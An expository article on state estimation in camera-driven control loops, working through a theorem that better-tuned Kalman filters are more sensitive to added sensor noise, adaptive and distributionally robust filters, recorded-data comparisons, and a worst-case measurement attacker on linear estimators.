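# Accuracy versus robustness in perception-based control

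## How a camera-driven control loop estimates its state

Perception-based control is the automatic control of a machine using a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) or another sensor that produces far more numbers than the controller needs. The standard example is a car that keeps itself in its lane. Its controller needs the car's state, a short list of quantities, mainly the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The camera produces images, so software has to turn each image into a measurement, combine successive measurements into an estimate of the state, and use the estimate to steer.

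Designers usually tune the estimator for the smallest average error in nominal conditions, the ones they designed or trained it for. On the road, the camera then meets rain, glare, misalignment and perhaps deliberate interference. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that, for one class of filters, a lower nominal error means greater sensitivity to changes in sensor noise. The title is broader than the theorem, because "accuracy" and "robustness" each have several meanings in a control loop.

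The loop is easier to follow if we start with nominal conditions, where nothing is perturbed. In the numerical example below, we mainly vary the weight the filter gives to the camera, and we judge the estimate by its mean squared error.

### From image to steering and back

A cycle begins with the car in some state x. The image z depends on that state, which Dean, Matni and colleagues write as z = q(x) in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019). The function q is unknown because nobody has a formula for computing the pixels of a road scene from the car's position.

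A perception map goes the other way, from the image to part of the state. Programmers used to write such maps by hand. In the late 1990s Taylor, Košecká and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Vision-Based Lateral Control Strategies for Autonomous Highway Driving*, steered a Honda Accord at highway speeds with one such program. It searched each row of the image for white bars of the expected width, then looked for the straight line that best fit them. It used that line to compute the car's sideways offset at a fixed distance ahead and its angle to the road. They chose a line-fitting method that tolerates stray marks because shadows, cracks and other vehicles almost always produced some.

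The map from image to state is now usually a trained neural network. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) treats it as the inverse of the process that forms the image, and takes the training labels from a simpler, noisy sensor. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) simulates lane keeping with a network that uses the dashboard camera's view to estimate the lateral position of a car travelling at 25 metres per second. Another network in the same simulation computes the steering angle directly from the image and heading, a design called end-to-end. A modular design instead estimates the state explicitly from the image and uses that estimate to steer, so the mathematics of filters applies to it directly.

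A single measurement is not enough to steer by, because it contains noise, may leave out part of the state, and arrives late. The Accord's system processed 30 images a second, and each new position was available 57 milliseconds after the shutter closed. At 20 metres per second, the car travels more than a metre in that time.

A filter keeps a running estimate of the car's state. It uses the last estimate and the last steering command to predict where the car should be now, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects the estimate by some fraction of the difference. This difference is called the innovation, and it can correct several quantities at once. *Vehicle steering* (Astrom and Murray, 2019) gives the example of a car that measures only its lateral position. If the measured position is repeatedly to the left of the prediction, the car must be pointing further left than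 estimated, so the filter adjusts heading as well as position. In the paper's simulated drive down a curvy road, the estimation error settles after about four vehicle lengths.

The controller then multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers. In Astrom and Murray's design, the steering angle is 0.49 times the estimated offset from the car's line, measured in wheelbases, plus about 0.74 times the estimated heading, with the sign reversed to bring the car back to its line. Suppose a car with a 3-metre wheelbase is exactly on its line, but the estimate puts it 30 centimetres to the left. The controller turns the wheels almost three degrees to the right, the car moves right, and the camera takes its next image from there. If the perception map is accurate on that image, the innovation moves the estimate back toward the car's true position and the controller steers left again. By then the error has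 displaced the car, and the loop needs further cycles to correct that.

### The linear model and the filter gain

Most of the theory describes this loop with two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how the command u changes it, and C which parts of it the sensor measures. The disturbance w represents gusts and bumps and has variance Q, while the measurement error v has variance R. (With several quantities, Q and R are covariance matrices.) For example, in the linearised car model of Khazraei and colleagues, one row of A adds 0.25 times the heading to the lateral position at each 0.01-second step. A heading error of 0.02 radians, about one degree, therefore moves the car half a metre sideways in a second.

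Dean and colleagues treat the camera and perception map together as one noisy sensor whose output is Cx plus an error v, so the image does not appear in these equations. This lets them apply decades of linear theory to the problem. The error v must then include every mistake the perception map makes.

The filter works in two steps. With x̂ for the estimate and x̂⁻ for the prediction:

x̂⁻(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t)

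x̂(t+1) = x̂⁻(t+1) + K [ y(t+1) − C x̂⁻(t+1) ]

The square bracket holds the innovation, and K is the filter gain. When the sensor measures a single quantity directly, the updated estimate equals the prediction if K = 0 and the measurement if K = 1. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) describes the gain as the degree to which the filter trusts the measurement. The word "trusts" is useful but a little misleading. If Q and R are constant, the gain quickly settles at a fixed value, which engineers can compute in advance, and it then stays the same in clear weather and heavy rain.

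The Kalman filter is the linear filter whose gain gives the smallest mean squared error when the model and the noise statistics are correct. For a single quantity measured directly, let M be the variance of the prediction's error. Then

K = M / (M + R).

An innovation can come from error in the prediction or the measurement, and its total variance is M + R. The gain is the share of that variance due to prediction error, M/(M + R). Lowering the assumed R raises the gain. Raising the assumed Q does too, because M is the variance carried forward from the previous estimate plus Q, the variance of the new disturbance. *Notes on Kalman Filter (KF, EKF, ESKF, IEKF, IESKF)* (2024) describes the same two effects in the matrix version.

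The gain depends on the values of Q and R that the designer assumes, not on the actual noise. Welch and Bishop explain that the measurement noise covariance R is usually easier to determine than the process noise covariance Q, because designers can take sample measurements beforehand but cannot observe the process noise directly. Designers sometimes enlarge Q to make up for a crude model. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) describes the normal practice as trying different values and scoring the results. Taylor and colleagues estimated both covariances from trial runs of the Accord and computed the gain that minimised the steady-state error. Their filter was therefore optimal for the roads and light of those trial runs, and for other conditions only to the extent that they were similar.

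Welch and Bishop show the effect of a wrong R with a filter that estimates a constant voltage from 50 readings with a noise of 0.1 volts. With the correct R of 0.01, the filter balances quick response against smoothness. An R a hundred times too large makes the estimate smooth but slow to reach the true value, and one a hundred times too small makes it jump about with the noise.

The effect of the gain is easiest to see in the estimation error, e = x − x̂. Subtracting the filter's equations from the model's gives

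e(t+1) = (I − KC) [ A e(t) + w(t) ] − K v(t+1).

In the one-variable case with C = 1, raising K towards 1 shrinks the first term, which contains the inherited error and the new disturbance, but enlarges the second, which contains the camera's error, so tuning K is always a compromise between the two.

The steering command has dropped out of this equation, because car and model receive the same command. The influence in the other direction remains. If the controller applies u = −L x̂, with L the feedback gain, the car obeys

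x(t+1) = (A − BL) x(t) + BL e(t) + w(t),

so the estimation error acts on the car like an extra, unwanted steering input. In the linear model, then, errors pass from the estimate to the car and stop there. With a learned perception map they can come back. Khazraei and colleagues let the map's error depend on the state, with smaller values near the training data, and Dean and colleagues bound how fast it grows with distance from the training points. An estimation error that pushes the car off its usual line also takes the camera to views on which the map may do worse, and the next measurement carries the result.

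Dean and colleagues add that perception errors will not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which much of the optimality theory assumes. That alone is a mild problem, because the Kalman filter is still the best linear filter for any zero-mean noise of known variance, as long as the errors are independent from one moment to the next. But a shadow that lies across the lane for two seconds distorts about sixty images in a row in much the same way, so their errors are not independent.

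### A one-variable example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show most of the effects in numbers. Take a = 0.9 for the matrix A, C = 1 and Q = R = 1. Leave out the command, which does not affect the estimation error:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

At each step, the state shrinks by a tenth and a random disturbance of variance 1 shifts it. The sensor measures the state with an error of variance 1.

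To find the Kalman gain, let P be the variance of the estimation error after a measurement, once the filter has settled. Over one step the model multiplies the error by 0.9, hence its variance by 0.81, and the disturbance adds 1:

M = 0.81 P + 1.

The gain is K = M / (M + 1), and the correction reduces the variance from M to (1 − K) M, so that

P = M / (M + 1).

Putting this P into the equation for M and clearing the fraction leaves M² − 0.81 M − 1 = 0. The positive root is M = 1.484. Therefore K = 1.484 / 2.484 = 0.597, and P is 0.597 as well. (Gain and error variance coincide only because R = 1; for this system P = K R in general.)

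The filter thus moves its estimate about 60 per cent of the way towards each new measurement. For comparison, a filter that ignores the sensor (K = 0) has an error variance of 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and one that copies the sensor (K = 1) has a variance of 1. Any other fixed gain between them gives

P(K) = [ (1 − K)² + K² ] / [ 1 − 0.81 (1 − K)² ].

This formula lets us calculate how much a wrong assumption about the noise worsens the estimate while the true noise stays the same. The table keeps the assumed Q at 1 and varies the assumed R.

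| Assumed R | Resulting gain K | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.836 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| 0.25 | 0.824 | 0.728 |

The gain depends on Q and R only through their ratio. A designer who assumes Q = 4 and R = 1 gets a gain of 0.824, and so does one who assumes Q = 1 and R = 0.25.

### Which accuracy, and against what

The example makes it possible to pull apart three things that people mean by a more accurate system.

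A filter can be better tuned without changing the sensor, by moving only the gain K towards the nominal optimum. For example, when a designer corrects the assumed R from 4 to 1, the error variance falls from 0.836 to 0.597. Al Makdah and colleagues use the word in this sense. Better tuning does not always mean a higher gain, because a designer who started with a gain of 0.824 would have to lower it.

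Suppose instead that a better camera cuts the true R from 1 to 0.25 and the designer recomputes the gain. The optimal gain rises to 0.824, which was too high for the old camera, and the error variance drops to 0.206.

The perception network may instead have a lower test error, which is its average error on images kept out of training. If the test images resemble the road, this can have the same effect on the filter as a better camera. But retraining replaces the whole function from pixels to position, and the test error is a poor guide to how that function behaves on images unlike the test set. Two networks with the same test error can differ in how fast their errors grow as images become less like the training data, and in how strongly they react to a small change in the pixels.

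"Robust" also needs a careful definition, since a measurement can go wrong in at least four ways. First, the noise v may increase, remaining random with mean zero but with a variance above 1. Al Makdah and colleagues give rain as an example, using error statistics from the driving simulator CARLA. Nobody chooses the individual errors, and only the average over all of them matters.

An adversary, by contrast, may add a signal to the measurements, choosing all its values to do the most damage within a limit on the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values over time). Al Makdah and colleagues distinguish this case from their own, which concerns average degradation rather than a single worst perturbation.

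A steady offset adds the same amount to every measurement, as happens when a knock turns the camera slightly to one side. Even if the offset is tiny at each step, its total energy grows for as long as it lasts, so it will exceed any fixed energy limit if it lasts long enough.

Finally, the sensor may have a scale error and report (1 + ε) x instead of x. For example, if a car's software assumes the wrong camera height, it misreads all lateral distances by the same percentage. The other three perturbations add something to the measurement regardless of what the car is doing, whereas a scale error grows with the state. It adds a term −K ε x(t+1) to the error equation, so the estimation error depends on where the car is and hence on how the controller steers. It also changes the effective strength of the feedback. A loop's stability margin is how much that strength can change before the loop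 becomes unstable.

Whether accuracy reduces robustness depends on which of the three kinds of accuracy and which of the four kinds of perturbation are meant. The theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues is about accuracy from tuning a filter and robustness to an increase in noise. The concern that a highly accurate neural network is easy to fool is about low test error and perturbations chosen by an adversary, so it would need a different argument.

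## The 2020 theorem that accurate filters are more sensitive to sensor noise

Al Makdah and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2019 and revised it in March 2020. Their theorem is about the designer's choice of the constant gain K in a linear filter. They model the perturbation as an increase in the variance R of the measurement noise, and measure performance by the mean squared error of the estimate once the filter has settled.

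The perception map is fixed and enters the theorem only through R. Designers estimate R from a finite set of training data, so a set with few rainy images gives an estimate that is too low for rain. The theorem compares how much accuracy filters with different gains lose when R is underestimated.

### Error and sensitivity as functions of the gain

Both quantities come from the earlier equation for the estimation error. Write F for (I − KC)A, the matrix that carries an old error into the next step, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the error once the filter has settled. The inherited error, the new disturbance and the new measurement error are independent, so their covariances add up:

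Σ = F Σ Fᵀ + (I − KC) Q (I − KC)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ.

(The superscript T denotes the transpose.) This is a Lyapunov equation, which has exactly one solution if the filter is stable, meaning that old errors decay to zero. The nominal error P(K) is the trace of Σ, the sum of the error variances of all the state variables.

The sensitivity S(K) is the derivative of P(K) with respect to R. With several measurements, it is the rate at which P(K) grows when each of them gets the same small amount of extra variance. Since R appears only in the last term, differentiating leaves a simpler Lyapunov equation,

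Θ = F Θ Fᵀ + K Kᵀ,

and S(K) is the trace of Θ. A derivative normally describes only small changes. Here, though, P(K) is a straight line in R with slope S(K), so the sensitivity gives the exact increase in error for any amount of extra noise, as long as the gain stays the same.

For the one-variable example with a = 0.9 and Q = R = 1, the equation reduces to

S(K) = K² / [ 1 − 0.81 (1 − K)² ].

The Kalman gain of 0.597 has a nominal error of 0.597 and a sensitivity of 0.411. A gain of 0.3 has a larger nominal error, 0.962, but a sensitivity of only 0.149. As functions of the true noise variance R, their errors are

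K = 0.597: 0.187 + 0.411 R

K = 0.3: 0.812 + 0.149 R.

The lines cross at R = 2.39. Below that value, the Kalman filter designed for R = 1 gives the better estimate, and above it the lower-gain filter does. If rain raises the true R to 5, the Kalman filter's error is 2.24 and the lower-gain filter's is 1.56.

### The trade-off and why it is strict

The trade-off remains even when the designer can choose any gain K. Al Makdah and colleagues pose the choice as a constrained problem, in which they limit either nominal error or sensitivity and minimise the other. Theorems 3.3 and 3.5 of their paper together characterise the best gain and prove that the trade-off is strict. Any filter less sensitive than the Kalman filter is also less accurate under nominal conditions, and the filters that solve the problem cannot improve on either measure without getting worse on the other.

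The best gain follows from attaching a price λ to nominal error and minimising S(K) + λ P(K). The matrix Θ + λΣ obeys a single Lyapunov equation, found by adding the two above:

Θ + λΣ = F (Θ + λΣ) Fᵀ + (I − KC) λQ (I − KC)ᵀ + K (λR + I) Kᵀ.

This has the same form as the equation for Σ, with λQ in place of Q and λR + I in place of R. The same calculation that yields the Kalman gain therefore yields the gain that minimises the trace. It uses a Riccati equation, the matrix version of the quadratic equation for M in the one-variable example:

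X = A X Aᵀ − A X Cᵀ ( C X Cᵀ + λR + I )⁻¹ C X Aᵀ + λQ

K = X Cᵀ ( C X Cᵀ + λR + I )⁻¹.

To see why the trade-off is strict, compare the best gains at two prices. Let K₁ be the best gain at the higher price λ₁ and K₂ a different gain that is best at the lower price λ₂, and write S₁, P₁, S₂ and P₂ for their sensitivities and errors. Each gain wins at its own price, so

S₁ + λ₁ P₁ < S₂ + λ₁ P₂

S₂ + λ₂ P₂ < S₁ + λ₂ P₁.

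Adding these inequalities gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(P₁ − P₂) < 0, so P₁ is smaller than P₂. The lower inequality then implies that S₂ is smaller than S₁. A larger weight on nominal error therefore always gives a more accurate and more sensitive filter.

The tradeoff is strict, but the amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness depends on K. Near the Kalman gain, a small reduction in K barely raises the nominal error, which is at its minimum there, while the sensitivity falls at a steady rate. In the one-variable system, lowering the gain from 0.597 to 0.5 raises the nominal error by 5 per cent and cuts the sensitivity by 24 per cent. Lowering it further to 0.3 sacrifices much more accuracy.

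| Gain K | Error at R = 1 | Sensitivity S | Error at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman for R = 1) | 0.597 | 0.411 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.313 | 1.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.962 | 0.149 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

### The robust filter is a Kalman filter for a noisier sensor

The Riccati equation above has a simpler reading. The following step is a derivation made here, not a result from the paper. Put X = λM and divide the equation by λ. The factor λ cancels everywhere except next to the identity matrix:

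M = A M Aᵀ − A M Cᵀ ( C M Cᵀ + R + I/λ )⁻¹ C M Aᵀ + Q

K = M Cᵀ ( C M Cᵀ + R + I/λ )⁻¹.

This is the ordinary Kalman filter for a sensor whose noise covariance is R + I/λ. A designer would therefore get the "robust" filter by entering too large an R into the standard formula. For example, the gain of 0.3 in the table is the Kalman gain for R = 5.39 (λ = 0.228), and the gain of 0.5 is the one for R = 1.68.

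The theorem is less surprising than its title suggests, because each noise level has its own best gain, so no constant gain is best in both clear weather and rain. The theorem also shows that the filters with inflated R are the right ones to choose from. For any filter outside this family, some member of the family is no more sensitive to added noise and at least as accurate in nominal conditions.

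The equivalence also explains a remark in Al Makdah and colleagues' abstract that larger and more varied training data give robust performance but limit nominal accuracy. Suppose the designer adds rainy images to the data used to estimate R. If the map makes larger errors on them, the estimate of R rises and the gain falls. The filter then performs better in rain and worse in sunshine, as if the designer had lowered λ.

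One weakness of the definition is that the term I/λ adds the same variance to every measurement, whatever its units. For a car that measures its position in metres and its heading in radians, a variance of 0.1 means a typical error of about 30 centimetres in position but 18 degrees in heading. The term also can't model rain that blurs a camera but doesn't affect a wheel sensor, because that would need extra variance on the camera alone.

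### A better sensor

The theorem implies that even switching to a better sensor can make the filter more sensitive. Suppose a new camera cuts R from 1 to 0.1 and the designer recomputes the Kalman gain. The gain rises to 0.915, the nominal error falls to 0.091, and the sensitivity doubles to 0.842.

If fog adds 4 to the noise variance of each camera, the true R becomes 4.1 for the new camera and 5 for the old one. The estimation error is then 3.46 with the new camera and 2.24 with the old one, so the new camera gives the worse estimate even though its measurements are less noisy.

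A better sensor makes the loop less robust only because the designer responds by raising the gain, which makes the loop follow the measurements more closely. If the designer had installed the new camera and left the gain at 0.597, the error would have been 0.228 in clear weather and 1.87 in fog, both lower than with the old camera.

The result also depends on the assumption that fog adds the same variance to both cameras. If fog instead multiplies the variance by five, the new camera's variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and its error is 0.43, far below the old system's 2.24. S(K) is defined in terms of added variance, so a designer cannot use it to determine which kind of fog to expect.

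### The simulations

Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated vehicle whose measurement noise is R = 0.1 in nominal conditions and 2.5 in degraded ones. They compare the Kalman filter designed for R = 0.1 with the robust filter for λ = 0.307. The Kalman filter has the smaller error in nominal conditions but the larger error in degraded ones.

By the equivalence above, the robust filter is the Kalman filter for R = 0.1 + 1/0.307, or about 3.36. That is more noise than the vehicle meets even in the degraded case, so a Kalman filter for R = 2.5 would do better in both conditions. The one-variable system with the same noise values gives a rough idea of the differences in error. In nominal conditions, the error is 0.59 with the robust filter and 0.09 with the Kalman filter for R = 0.1. In degraded conditions, the errors are 1.09 and 2.11.

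Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often conditions are bad. Because the error of a fixed-gain filter is linear in R, its average over a long drive depends only on the average R. The constant gain with the lowest average error is therefore the Kalman gain for the average R. Suppose R is 2.5 for a tenth of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so that its average is 0.34. The best constant gain then has an average error of 0.27 and the Kalman filter for R = 0.1 has 0.29, while the robust filter with λ = 0.307 has 0.64. The robust filter beats the filter for R = 0.1 on average only if the bad conditions last about a third of the time. (A designer may of course care more about the worst tenth of the drive than about the average.)

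The paper also compares six estimators under error distributions from the CARLA simulator. The estimators that did better under the nominal distribution tended to do worse when the distribution changed, which fits the theorem. This test is closer to practice, since weather can change more than the variance of a perception map's errors. But it uses only six estimators and one simulator, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is on a real road.

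The last set of curves plots the trade-off for the whole closed loop, using the controlled system's performance instead of the estimation error. These curves are numerical, and the theorems do not cover them. A proof is easy to add for one standard design, in which the feedback gain L minimises an expected quadratic cost. By a classical identity, the average cost then equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of Σ. In the one-variable system, that sum is a fixed multiple of P(K), so the trade-off in estimation carries over directly to control. For other controllers, the curves are still the only evidence.

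### What the sensitivity leaves out

The theorem covers only robustness to sensor noise. With R = 1, the error is 0.187 Q + 0.411 for the Kalman gain and 0.812 Q + 0.149 for the gain of 0.3. The filter that is more robust to sensor noise is therefore more than four times as sensitive to process noise, the disturbances on the system itself. If gusts of wind raise Q from 1 to 5 while the camera works normally, the Kalman filter's error rises to 1.34 and the other filter's rises to 4.21.

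This seems a more serious limitation than any in the proofs. A low gain protects the estimate from a bad camera by relying on the model, so it exposes the estimate to everything the model leaves out. A designer who expected rough wind and trusted the camera could use the same mathematics to argue for a gain above the nominal optimum, giving up some nominal accuracy for robustness to wind.

In the last row of the table, K = 0, so the filter ignores the camera. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, and it counts as the most robust filter. Its error is 5.26 whatever the true R. The error of the Kalman filter designed for R = 1 rises to that level only when the true R reaches 12.4. Low sensitivity means that the error changes little, but an engineer who asks for robustness usually wants the error to stay small.

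This extreme case requires a stable system, because errors in the prediction must die out without correction. Errors in a car's predicted lateral position do not die out this way, so if the filter ignored the camera, each gust would leave a permanent error and the variance would grow without limit. For an unstable system, a usable estimate requires some dependence on the sensor, so the sensitivity has a minimum above zero. If the state grew by a tenth at each step instead of shrinking by a tenth, the lowest possible S would be 1 − 1/1.21 = 0.174, at a gain of 0.174.

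Since S(K) is an average over random noise, a low value is also no guarantee against an adversary.

### Filters that re-estimate the noise

All of this assumes a fixed gain. The filter could instead be designed to detect the rain and lower its own gain, and it has at least some of the information needed to do so. In the one-variable system, the innovations of the Kalman filter have a variance of 2.48 in nominal conditions and 7.81 when the true R rises to 5. A filter that tracks the size of its innovations should easily detect this increase.

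If such a filter always had the correct current value of R, it would use the best gain for each condition and the theorem would no longer apply to it. In the example where conditions are bad a tenth of the time, its average error would be 0.19 if each condition lasted long enough for the filter to settle, compared with 0.27 for the best constant gain. The benefit of a real filter depends on how close it can come to this error.

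Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse one such filter in *Variational Robust Kalman Filters*. At each step, the filter sets its new estimate of the noise variance to ρ times the old estimate plus (1 − ρ) times the latest evidence, where ρ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The evidence is the squared difference between the measurement and the updated state estimate, corrected for the uncertainty of that state estimate. After the noise changes, the variance estimate closes most of the gap to the new value within about 1/(1 − ρ) steps. Under constant noise, it keeps fluctuating, with a variance proportional to (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). A smaller ρ therefore makes the filter react faster but makes its noise estimate less steady.

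They tested this with a variance that jumped from 0.1 to 2.5 after 2,000 steps and back after another 2,000. The vehicle simulation by Al Makdah and colleagues also used these two noise levels. For four values of ρ between 0.97 and 0.995, the simulated speed of adjustment matched the formula. In another simulation, where the variance rose and fell smoothly between 0.1 and 0.3, the root-mean-square position error was 0.092 for the adaptive filter and 0.130 for a Kalman filter with R fixed at 0.1.

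So a trade-off remains, but it seems much milder than the one in the theorem. With ρ = 0.99 and Gaussian errors, the estimated variance fluctuates by about 10 per cent. In the one-variable system, assuming an R that is 10 per cent too high raises the nominal error by less than 0.2 per cent. The bigger problem comes just after the noise level changes. At ρ = 0.99 the estimate takes around 100 steps to adjust, or more than three seconds for a camera taking 30 images a second. In that time, a car at 25 metres per second travels about 80 metres with the wrong gain. The adjustment is fast enough for rain but too slow to help much with a patch of glare.

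A filter should ignore a single wild measurement but learn a lasting increase in noise, so Li and colleagues describe robustness and adaptivity as competing objectives. Their filter calculates the probability that each reading is an outlier and learns less from likely outliers. In a simulation where one reading in twenty had a hundred times the usual variance, the version of their filter that discounts outliers without adapting had a position error of 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the Kalman filter.

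A harder problem is that large innovations can have more than one cause. In the same one-variable system, with the gain at 0.597, the innovation variance is 7.81 when rain raises R to 5, and 7.09 when wind raises Q to 5 and the camera is fine. These variances are close, but the filter should lower its gain in the rain and raise it in the wind. A filter that treats every large innovation as sensor noise will lower its gain in both cases.

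The signs of successive innovations help to distinguish the two cases. In the rain, they tend to be opposite, because the filter follows a bad measurement and then has to return. In the wind, they tend to be the same, because the filter is lagging behind a real movement. Some designs adjust both variances. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025), on vision-based filtering for approach manoeuvres, re-estimates R from the innovations and also adapts Q. Its method is meant to avoid "static, overly conservative sensor models", which fairly describes a filter with inflated R.

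Guarantees for this kind of adaptation exist, but they are narrow. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) proves that a particular online update of R is unbiased if the filter's calculated covariances already equal the true ones, so a correct filter does not tend to drift away from the correct R. The result does not cover a filter that starts with the wrong R after the weather has changed.

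*Online Learning of Kalman Filtering* (2026) instead bounds the regret, which is the total extra error of a filter that learns as it runs compared with the best Kalman filter in hindsight. For bounded noise that follows no probability law and that an adversary might even choose, the regret in predicting measurements grows roughly as √T over T steps, so the average regret per step shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Because the comparison is with a single fixed filter, the bound shows that the learning filter catches up with the best constant design over a long run, but it doesn't show how quickly the filter adapts when conditions change.

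### Filters designed for a range of noise

Distributionally robust filters instead aim to minimize error under the worst noise distribution in a set that the designer specifies around the nominal one. The set usually contains every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. This distance measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) explains that the radius of the set controls the trade-off between performance and robustness, so choosing the radius is the same kind of choice as choosing λ.

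In the simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (2018), the robust filter did about as well as the classical one when the uncertainty was small and varied over time, and clearly better when it was large. These comparisons used whichever radius gave the lowest steady-state error, but a designer has to choose the radius beforehand.

*Distributionally Robust Kalman Filter* (Jang, Hakobyan and Yang, 2025) derives a version with a constant gain. An optimisation done in advance finds the least favourable noise covariances, and the filter is the ordinary Kalman filter for those covariances. If only R is uncertain, the one-variable case gives a filter to which the 2020 theorem applies. The least favourable variance within a radius θ of R is (√R + θ)². With R = 1 and θ = 1.32 this is 5.39, which gives a gain of 0.3, the same filter as before.

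If Q is as uncertain as R, the least favourable Q and R both become 5.39, so their ratio stays at 1 and the gain remains 0.597. In this example, the filter that is robust to both kinds of noise is the nominal Kalman filter. This supports the objection that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on considering the sensor alone.

The main optimality theorem of Jang and colleagues is compatible with the adaptive reply. In the long run, no filter that uses only past and present measurements, adaptive or not, has a lower worst-case error than theirs. In that worst case, the noise always takes its least favourable form, and a filter gains nothing by adapting to constant noise of a known kind. Adapting helps in milder conditions. For a true R anywhere between 0.1 and 2.5, the constant robust gain in the one-variable system is 0.427, and its error in clear weather is 0.47. A filter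 that had learned the correct R would have an error of 0.09 there and would do as well as the constant filter in the rain.

### Tests on recorded data

*WRAP* (Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether adaptation works outside simulation. It compares a fixed filter, two classical adaptive filters and a neural network that predicts the noise statistics, each with and without a distributionally robust gain. One data set has 18 indoor flights by a small drone, which located itself by ultra-wideband radio and inertial sensors while moving obstacles sometimes blocked the signals. The other has six outdoor runs by a robot with satellite positioning. The table shows how much each method reduced the position error relative to the fixed filter. Negative numbers mean the error increased.

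| Source of the noise statistics | Drone | Drone, robust gain | Outdoor robot | Outdoor robot, robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 3.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Neural network | 19.8% | 27.4% | 16.1% | 15.7% |
| Sage–Husa (classical) | −3.1% | 1.8% | −38.6% | 3.0% |
| Variational Bayes (classical) | −2.5% | 1.3% | −24.0% | 7.1% |

Both classical adaptive filters did worse than the fixed filter, which did not adapt. Jang and colleagues attribute the failure on the outdoor runs to satellite errors that stayed in the same direction for a long time. The filter's estimate gradually came to agree with the wrong positions, so its innovations became small. On a standard measure that should average 3, the fixed filter's innovations scored 0.13, while its true position errors scored 22.7. Because the innovations were small, the classical filters treated the sensor as excellent and cut the assumed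 standard deviation of the satellite measurements to about a tenth of the value the receiver reported. They therefore followed the wrong measurements even more closely.

This is a serious problem for the adaptive reply, because the filter changed its gain in the wrong direction just when the sensor readings were misleading. The reply works for added zero-mean noise, which makes the innovations larger. Innovations can be a poor basis for setting the gain when the sensor has a persistent offset, a case the 2020 theorem does not consider either.

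The neural network avoided the problem on the drone data because it had learned from flights with known true positions, which did not include the 18 test flights. Its success outdoors is weaker evidence, because it was trained and tested on the same six runs. Even on the drone data, in one of the four arrangements of radio anchors, the network alone raised the average error from 0.211 to 0.224 metres, while the fixed noise model with the robust gain lowered it to 0.178 metres.

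The robust gain helped the classical filters most, turning a 38.6 per cent loss into a 3 per cent improvement by giving less weight to measurements whose variance the adaptive step had underestimated. Wang, Zhou and colleagues likewise combine online estimates of the noise covariances with a distributionally robust estimator in *A Stability Guaranteed Distributionally Robust Adaptive Kalman Filter for Dual Uncertainties*. The designer must still decide how far to distrust the estimated noise, and too much distrust reduces accuracy when the estimate is right. The trade-off in the 2020 theorem is then smaller, because it concerns only the noise that adaptation missed.

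## A worst-case attacker on the Kalman filter

Al Makdah and colleagues made the measurement noise larger but left it random. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, add an attacker who sees the noise and chooses the most damaging signal within a fixed energy limit. They vary the estimator, perturb only the measurements, and compare the mean squared error of the state estimate with and without the attack. The 2020 theorem shows that a trade-off exists but not how severe it is. Zhang and colleagues relate its severity to observability, which is how strongly differences in the state affect the measurements.

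### The estimator as a matrix

Their system is the linear model from before without the steering command, and all its noise is Gaussian. The estimator receives the measurements y(0) to y(N), stacked into one long vector Y, and multiplies them by a matrix L to estimate the state at time k:

x̂(k) = L Y.

The estimator is a filter if k = N and a smoother if k is smaller, since it then also uses later measurements to estimate an earlier state. A Kalman filter fits this form because its estimate is a weighted sum of past measurements. In the one-variable example with a = 0.9 and K = 0.597, the weights are 0.597 on the newest measurement, 0.216 on the one before, then 0.078, and so on.

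Zhang and colleagues compare two kinds of expected error, the standard risk SR and the adversarial risk AR:

SR(L) = E ‖x(k) − L Y‖²

AR(L) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖x(k) − L (Y + δ)‖² ].

The vector δ holds the attacker's additions to all the measurements, and ε² limits their total energy. The attacker can concentrate that energy on one measurement or spread it over several. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the true state and every measurement, including future ones. No real attacker knows that much, so AR is pessimistic for any given ε.

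### Finding the worst perturbation

Let b = x(k) − L Y be the error before the attack. The attacker chooses δ to maximise ‖b − Lδ‖². This problem is not convex, so a local search from one starting point may stop at a local maximum, but for a linear estimator there is an efficient way to find the global maximum.

It starts from the singular value decomposition of L. This gives perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ in the space of measurement sequences, which L turns into perpendicular errors along u₁, …, uₙ, magnified by factors σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. If bᵢ is the part of b along uᵢ, the worst perturbation has the component −σᵢ bᵢ / (μ − σᵢ²) along vᵢ. The single unknown μ is at least σ₁², and the budget determines it:

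Σ σᵢ² bᵢ² / (μ − σᵢ²)² = ε².

As μ rises from σ₁², the left side normally falls from infinity to zero, so exactly one value fits and a computer can find it by bisection. (If b has no component along u₁, the sum may stay below ε². Then μ = σ₁² and the attacker spends the remaining energy along v₁.)

When the budget is small, μ is large and the perturbation is nearly proportional to −Lᵀb, which increases the existing error in roughly its current direction. When the budget is large, most of the perturbation's energy lies along v₁, the direction that L magnifies most.

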